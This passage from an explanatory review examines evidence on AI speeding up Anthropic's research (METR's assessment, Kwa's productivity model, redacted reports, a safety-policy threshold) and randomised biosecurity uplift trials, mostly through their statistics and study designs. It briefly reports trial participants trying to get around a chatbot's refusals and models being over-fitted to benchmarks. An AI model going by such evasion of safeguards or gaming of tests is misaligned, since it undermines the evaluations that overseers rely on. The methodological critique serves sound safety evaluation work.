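Research teams can face the same problem, because checking a claim often takes longer than generating one. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The teams could use Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants, and a silent observer in each team recorded what they did with the results.

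The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted the result unchanged once and modified it five times. For the other 27, the observers recorded no decision. All three teams reported that they didn't have enough time to take in what AI produced, a problem that Sankaran and Banerjee call a "consumption bottleneck". One team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. On another team, Claude drafted a summary full of unexplained acronyms, and the author's teammates found it hard to understand.

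A case like this can show that a problem occurs and suggest what later studies should measure. It can also include details that Jellyfish's records would not show, such as a team deciding to switch AI off for its most important step.

The study can't show that AI caused the problem, because no team worked without it. People with 100 minutes to write a paper might skip the checking whatever tools they had. People may also have made the 27 missing decisions privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record them, so the gap doesn't show that the teams used 27 results unchecked. The three teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had the same task and deadline and came from the same organisation. Nobody scored the papers, so the rest of the title, *The AI Worked. The Research Didn't*, goes beyond the evidence. Sankaran and Banerjee are more careful in the text,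 where they call their findings hypotheses.

Researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of the deadline by randomising both. If teams with 100 minutes skipped as much checking without AI as with it, the deadline would be the more likely cause.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per contributor counts only code merged into the company's shared codebase, so code stuck in review can't inflate it. But coding is only part of a researcher's job. In July 2026, Kwa worked out what the increase would mean for a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

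Kwa's simplest model combines code with everything else a researcher produces:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Output rises less than code because researchers also need to decide which experiments to run and interpret the results.

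This formula assumes a fixed value for how well code can substitute for other work, so Kwa tried a more general formula in which that value, called the elasticity of substitution, can vary. The elasticity is 1 in the simple formula, lower if code is of little use without more of the other work, and higher if code can replace that work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in total output |
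|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Every row fits the same eightfold increase in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who get faster at coding shift time to other work, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. The extra code adds less value when the speed-up is larger, so total output is almost the same in both cases.

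The two effects cancel so closely only because code increased about eightfold. If M is the factor by which code increased, moving the elasticity slightly away from 1 changes output by a percentage proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. If code had instead increased 64-fold, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would imply that output had risen by factors of 3.8 and 17.

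The result is much more sensitive to β. Output rises by a factor of 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time on code before AI, and by a factor of 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa keeps β at one half for simplicity and acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported the eightfold figure, warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The table shows how three possible problems with the figure would change the result in Kwa's simple model. The number for longer code comes from METR's first developer trial, and the other two cases are invented.

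| Possible problem | Real increase in useful code per person | Increase in total output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Half of today's code adds nothing | 4 times | 2 times |
| Occasional coders stop coding | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| All three | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

The estimate of 1.83 is rough because it comes from only ten developers, and its interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of Anthropic's increase. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. For longer code to explain this rise, AI-written code would have had to become much more verbose in those six months.

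Kwa's examples of low-value code at METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimated increase in output fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

Average output per contributor can rise just because the group of contributors changes. Suppose half of a company's contributors each write 10 units of code and the other half each write 1, for an average of 5.5. If the second group stops coding and is no longer counted, the average rises to 10, a 1.8-fold increase, although nobody is writing more. New contributors who write little code would have the opposite effect and hide part of any real gain.

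Kwa also assumes that other work stays the same and that researchers divide their time sensibly. If reviewing the extra code reduced other work by 20%, output would rise by a factor of 2.5, not 2.8. If AI made researchers 1.3 times as productive at other work too, the factor would be 3.2. If researchers write more code because it has become more fun, the model overstates its value.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

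METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts from how fast Anthropic's models are improving, so it does not need to convert code into research progress. The result already includes any delays from reviewing or coordination. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

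METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks how well models do on tasks with checkable answers.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
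|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At the low end of 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also warns that Anthropic's models may have become over-fitted to the tests and that their earlier progress may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the acceleration look too large.

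METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this estimate, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. Some staff gave estimates as high as 12 times in informal polls, but METR gave these estimates little weight.

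### Crediting AI without a control group

Anthropic can't be compared with a version of itself that lacks AI, so it has to be compared with its own past. The simplest approach is to assume that the earlier pace would have continued, then look for anything besides AI that changed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, although it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Deciding how much of the remaining acceleration to credit to AI takes judgement, which interviews and internal records can inform.

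If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's added help would be 1.2 times the earlier one. The added help therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This factor measures only the growth in AI's contribution, because Anthropic's engineers already had AI tools during the earlier period.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI is too high because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, separate from what Anthropic uses to train its final models. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has good reason to give them more computing power. In the Redwood Research model described earlier, progress depends on labour with an exponent of 0.55 and computing power with an exponent of 0.45. If both grow by the same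 factor, labour accounts for about 55% of the acceleration, which reduces AI's share from 80% to 44%. AI's share would be higher if Anthropic couldn't expand its research computing that quickly.

Whether the extra computing power counts as an effect of AI depends on the estimand. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and Anthropic responds by doubling their computing power, so that progress doubles. If Anthropic added the computing power only because of AI, the whole increase is an effect of AI. But with computing power held fixed, AI would multiply progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. A regulator considering limits on computing power needs the second figure, because it measures how much AI could still speed up research under such a limit.

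OpenAI offers an informal comparison. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still being updated in November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. The change came with reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step by being rewarded for correct answers. Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same training method, adopted later.

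This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it is harder to reconcile with an 80% share for AI a year later. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's pace rose once and then stayed roughly steady, although the data are sparse. If that is right, AI's share could have grown only by other factors contributing less at about the same time. This is possible because a new training method may bring large gains at first and smaller ones later. If Anthropic's pace rises further as its AI tools improve, a single change in training method will become a less convincing explanation.

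### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

Outsiders can check part of the case for an acceleration using the scores of Anthropic's released models, but they can't check how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

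The missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, both of which bear directly on the 80% figure. For instance, if algorithms began to improve faster before staff made heavy use of agents, AI would deserve less credit. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, halfway through the assessment, a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Even full disclosure might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

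Redactions in an earlier report hid how close Anthropic was to doubling the speed of its research with AI. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

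That number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its review below, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had done so by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low at that time. The case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is weaker if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. There is too little public evidence on Anthropic's research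 computing to settle this.

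## What do biosecurity trials with novices show?

Safety policies like Anthropic's also have thresholds for help with biological weapons. Dangerous biology has usually required years of training, which few people have. Governments and AI companies want to know whether AI can replace that training, because many more people could then attempt such work.

Luca Righetti explains in a post for METR (2026) that companies could once offer some reassurance by pointing out that their models did worse than experts on biology tests, but the models then overtook the experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But laboratory work also takes practical skill, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

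Two trials compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The first, in a laboratory, found no significant gain on its main measure. In the second, which used computer-based tasks, AI more than tripled the share of correct answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly chose 77 of them to have access to AI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

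Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the study does not cause disease. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got newer ones such as GPT-5 as they came out. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

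Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial started: the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who graded the work didn't know who had access to AI. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
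|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to eleven days.

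After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gives novices a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with it making them less likely to succeed.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a later step of a task has also passed the earlier ones. If a few more people in one group get started, that group can stay ahead at every later step. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

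### What the laboratory result rules out

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people completed the core tasks that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that biology experts and people with unusually good forecasting records had expected, on average, 12% without AI and 27% with it.

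The trial contradicts the forecasters' estimate of AI's effect as a difference in success rates, but not as a ratio. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 percentage points, and the trial's interval for the gain extends only to 6.9. Their forecast also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely (27 ÷ 12), which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that ratio. They may therefore have been right about how much AI would multiply the success rate, even though they were clearly wrong about how often novices would succeed.

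The difference in percentage points is the better measure of how many more people in a similar group would succeed with AI. The ratio matters more if people with real motives would work for longer than eight weeks and succeed more often even without AI. For example, if their success rate without AI were 30% rather than 6%, doubling it would add 30 percentage points instead of 6.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had raised the core success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

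We also can't treat 6.6% as the chance that a novice with internet access could make a virus, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The result does show that a few novices can complete all three core tasks without AI, which gives later trials a baseline. Righetti notes that experts had disagreed about how capable novices are.

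### Fifty-seven novices at computers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.) Ten of the novices, mostly from fields like English, film and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

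AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A 5% chance of a correct answer means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a probability of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 18%. AI therefore made a correct answer about 3.6 times as likely. The published interval of 2.63 to 6.87 would put accuracy with AI between 12% and 27%.

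Odds ratios exaggerate how much more likely success becomes, especially when success is already common. If people without AI were right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean that people with AI were right 81% of the time, which is 1.6 times as often. In the laboratory trial's cell culture task, success was 1.25 times as likely with AI, but the odds ratio was 1.79. We should therefore compare the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 with 3.6 for the other trial, not with its odds ratio of 4.16.

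The gain varied a lot between sets of problems. The table shows average scores on four of them.

| Problems | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% |
| One programming task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 17% | 78% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% |

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI gave no gain. People without AI scored 5 points higher, but the difference is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help because they had given every participant the key published paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. This would also explain why people without AI scored so much higher here than on the other problems. If so, some of AI's benefit on the other sets may come from finding the right information. But only about 15 people did this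 task, so chance could be hiding a real gain or loss.

The overall result is also less certain than you might expect from the number of questions, because the same ten people did six of the eight sets. Any unusual strengths or habits among them could affect most of the results.

### How both results can be true

Differences between the AI models probably explain little of the gap between the two trials' results, since both trials offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. However, only 11% of participants in the computer trial used Opus 4, which came out halfway through. Safety filters don't explain the gap either, because the laboratory participants had fewer of them and still gained less.

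A more natural explanation is that people still have to do the work themselves after AI tells them what to do. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they learned a lot by watching. But the need for practical skill doesn't by itself explain such a small gain. Suppose 10% of novices work out what to do, and 60% of those can carry it out, so 6% succeed. If AI quadruples the first share to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, 24% succeed. That is also a fourfold increase, which is far above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval.

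Therefore, either AI helped laboratory participants less with working out what to do, or the people it helped were worse at the practical work. Time could explain the first possibility. People without AI had at most an hour and a half for most questions in the computer trial, but they had eight weeks in the laboratory, so they could search, try something, see it fail and search again. This explanation fits the finding that AI made people faster at cell culture.

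AI also gave laboratory participants bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, looked at a planning decision in the molecular cloning task that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. According to laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used a workable choice in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

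The success rate after a workable choice was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%), so lack of practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The others might not have done as well even with better advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. These counts cover only the AI group, so they help explain why its members failed but don't show how much AI helped them.

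Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 result is therefore no longer a good guide to what current models can do, and a new trial could find a larger gain even if novices' practical skills haven't changed.

### Unskilled users and leaks between groups

A trial understates what skilled users would gain from AI if its participants use AI badly. In the laboratory trial, all but two of the 77 people in the AI group used it at least briefly, so adjusting for take-up would barely change the estimates. But some used it very little, and 40% never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. The group had received only four hours of training.

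More training might not have helped much, since Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture. But the estimate is imprecise, and people who are stuck may ask AI more questions, which would hide any benefit of using it more.

In the computer trial, AI working alone often did better than the novices using it. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices would have gained more by relying on the AI more. Some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so the trial may overstate the gain for novices without such experience.

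If AI helps, a trial will underestimate its effect when members of the control group use it too, a problem called contamination. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results, but couldn't block them at home. At the end of the study, 65 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had never used AI during it, four said they had, and seven gave no answer.

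If the other 11 people in the internet group all used AI and benefited as much as the AI group did, the measured gain would be 65 ÷ 76 = 86% of the true gain, so a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8.6. Some people may have lied about breaking the rules, but more than half of the internet group would have had to use AI to shrink the forecasters' predicted gain of 15 points to 6.9, the interval's upper limit.

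The computer trial had weaker controls. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search tab without AI summaries, and could track AI use only on their own platform. They argue that most people answering the written questions worked on site for hourly pay and had little reason to cheat.

The researchers used AI to classify participants' comments, and it recorded a refusal by an AI model for 22% of participants in the condition without AI. Either the classification is unreliable or some of these participants had used AI, in which case the true gain from AI is larger than the trial found. Widespread cheating is unlikely, though, because participants without AI scored only 5% on the virology test.

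In the laboratory trial, 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group left early or missed too many sessions. None of them completed the core tasks, and the main analysis counts them as failures, which is correct for measuring how many people finish when offered AI. If they had stayed and succeeded as often as everyone else, each group would have had about one more success, so the comparison would hardly change. The worst-case bounds are much wider, from −17 to +15 points, but they assume that everyone who left one group would have succeeded and everyone who left the other would have failed.

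Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison excludes people after random assignment. It would overstate the gain if AI made struggling participants more likely to leave, and understate it if AI made them more likely to stay. The two groups lost almost equal numbers, so neither bias is likely to be large.

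Participants in the computer trial could stop early if they were making no progress. If people without AI gave up sooner, the trial overstates how much AI would help if everyone worked for the full time. If some of them instead dropped out of the study, the most persistent people would remain in the control group, and the trial would understate the benefit of AI.

**Contact between participants.** Active Site put the two laboratory groups in separate rooms and blocked messaging during sessions, but participants could still meet outside those sessions. If the AI group passed good advice to the internet group, it would raise the internet group's results and make AI look less useful. Bad advice would lower those results and make AI look more useful.

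Contact within a room is a separate problem because it could make the published intervals too narrow. Participants attended either in the morning or in the afternoon, so there were four groups, each working at the same time and place. If one person found a good technique and neighbours copied it, their results would no longer be independent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, recorded how participants interacted. Similar records from a larger trial would show whether copying was common.

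In the computer trial, colleagues working at the same site could also have discussed questions. If people passed on what they had learned from AI, the trial understates the gain. The ten people who switched between conditions could likewise have carried their own knowledge from one condition to the other.

Participants in both trials necessarily knew whether they had AI. Those without AI may have been disappointed and tried less hard, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

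### Lessons from running the laboratory trial

Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, thinks such trials may understate AI's real-world effects. People may take months to learn to use a new model well, and other developers may need months to build useful tools around it. He also wants researchers to publish predictions in advance and describe their methods openly, which is one aim of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

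Trials are also hard to time because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR's post proposes in-depth trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between, and using the trials to check how far the quicker tests can be trusted. This plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

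The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which are both sets of biology questions. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Adding another model costs little once participants have been recruited, but comparing models with success rates near 6% would take hundreds of people per model.

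Safeguards also take months to build, so Righetti argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows that they are needed. The laboratory trial supports this advice, because its main result is consistent with AI either reducing novices' success or doubling it. A company that waited for a statistically significant result could release several more capable models before it got one.

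## What do biosecurity studies show about experts and groups?

The novices in both trials worked alone, but a group planning an attack might include a trained biologist. AI's effect on a lone novice is a poor predictor of its effect on such a group. AI may add nothing to what the biologist could tell the others, or it may provide information the biologist lacks. It may also help the others follow the biologist's advice, for instance by answering questions the biologist has no time for.

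The table gives invented scores out of ten for the plans that people would write in each case.

| What AI does | Novice alone, no AI | Novice alone, with AI | Group with an expert, no AI | Group with an expert, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the expert | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Adds to what the expert knows | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Helps others use the expert's advice | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Novices in a trial gain the same 3 points whether AI replaces the expert or adds to what the expert knows. But a group that has an expert gains nothing if AI only replaces that expert. If AI helps people use an expert's advice, the group gains 3 points, but novices in a trial gain nothing because they have no expert to advise them.

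### RAND's exercise with small groups

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a 2023 RAND study in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for a biological attack. There were four scenarios, with three teams working on each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two AI chatbots, which RAND did not name. RAND assigned access at random. The teams had seven weeks and did no laboratory work, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

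Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues don't report a confidence interval, but the 12 scores they list imply one from about −1.2 to 0.8. AI may therefore have made the plans worse, or improved them by up to about 0.8 points. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to rely on.

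These 12 teams had 36 members, but the sample size is 12, because each team wrote one plan and received one score. When researchers compare teams, N people in teams of m give about as much information as this many independent people:

N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here r is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when teammates share a score, so the 36 people count as 36 ÷ 3 = 12. If each member had taken a separate test and r had been 0.5, the 36 people would have counted as 18. Having eight experts rate each plan makes the scores more reliable but doesn't add any teams.

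On Mouton and colleagues' own figures, a difference of 0.22 points would become statistically significant only with about 16 times as many teams, or nearly 200. They thought they would need ten times as many to detect it, which looks optimistic.

With so few teams, random assignment can easily leave one condition with more expertise than the other. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with AI experience. But it did not publish a comparison of expertise between teams with and without AI.

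Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably affected its score much more than AI did. They added three more teams to one scenario, all with AI. Two teams of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25. The members of the third were very skilled with AI but had no background in biology or operations. They scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, although they skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Their success seems to have come from reading the scientific literature carefully, not from AI.

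The results from these extra teams suggest that composition matters, but they can't show whether AI helps some kinds of team more than others, because RAND had no similar teams without AI.

The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. One chatbot refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. The other answered more freely, but some of its users lost time checking its answers. A group using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

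Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the AI models of the time. The scores alone can't establish this, because the interval extends to a gain of 0.8 points. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought RAND may have overstated its results by announcing that such models did not increase the risk of an attack, since the exercise covered only planning.

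### OpenAI's study of biologists and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of people working alone. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, each on a different stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10.

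| Participants | Gain in accuracy with AI | Gain in completeness with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students | +0.25 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant give 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all 50, each would need a p-value below 0.001 to be significant, instead of the usual 0.05.

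OpenAI did not state confidence intervals for the gains, but it noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only measure. If this refers to the biologists, a 95% interval for their gain would be no wider than about −0.2 to 1.9 points. The correction for testing several measures protects against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that missing a real danger may be much worse. It could have avoided most of this problem by naming total accuracy as its main measure in advance.

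The biologists gained 0.63 points more from AI than the students did, but the two groups used different models. The biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. This difference alone, rather than expertise, could explain the biologists' larger gain.

On two of the five tasks, students with AI did as well as biologists without it. This suggests that AI can replace some of what an expert knows, at least in written answers. However, the students were more educated than OpenAI had intended, so they may have started closer to the biologists' level. They also had no biologist to consult, so the study can't show whether AI would have helped them use an expert's advice.

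The OpenAI and RAND results may differ little, since both are compatible with a gain of about half a point, although the studies used different scales. OpenAI suggested several reasons why its conclusion differed from RAND's, including that its participants worked alone.

### Trials in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies have since run trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists only one trial, by Anthropic, as of July 2025. Contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. The participants were in "groups of 8-10", which could mean teams or the number of people in each condition. If they were teams, there may have been very few.

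Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 combines this trial with expert ratings and automated tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described in the third safety level of the company's policy, so it released the model with that level's stricter safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. Graders counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these failures would have made the procedure fail.

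| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the group with Mythos Preview did significantly better. But it gives no intervals and doesn't explain how it assigned people to conditions. The biologists with Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than those with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three for their 16 hours of work, and they may have been better at the task. A gap of one failure between two such small groups is therefore weak evidence about the models.

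Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, so their expertise may have added little, at least on this written task.

Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and none of the groups came close to meeting it. In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no comparison group without AI, so this exercise did not measure uplift. Based on these results and on expert ratings, the company decided that the model did not reach its threshold for help with new kinds of biological weapons. It still applied its safeguards against help with known ones.

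In September 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which five teams, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. All the teams used Claude Mythos 5.1. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and the other three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

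Five teams are too few to support that conclusion. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all the others, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams out of five. The graders' difficulty in telling the plans apart is therefore weak evidence that the teams were equally good. Since every team had AI, the generalists might have come just as close to the specialists without it. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but this was only their own estimate.

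Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold for new weapons either, mainly because experts found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the decision but criticises Anthropic for relying on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, with no independent check. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, Anthropic has come to rely on informal judgement because its models keep passing the formal tests.

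### Rich description or larger trials?

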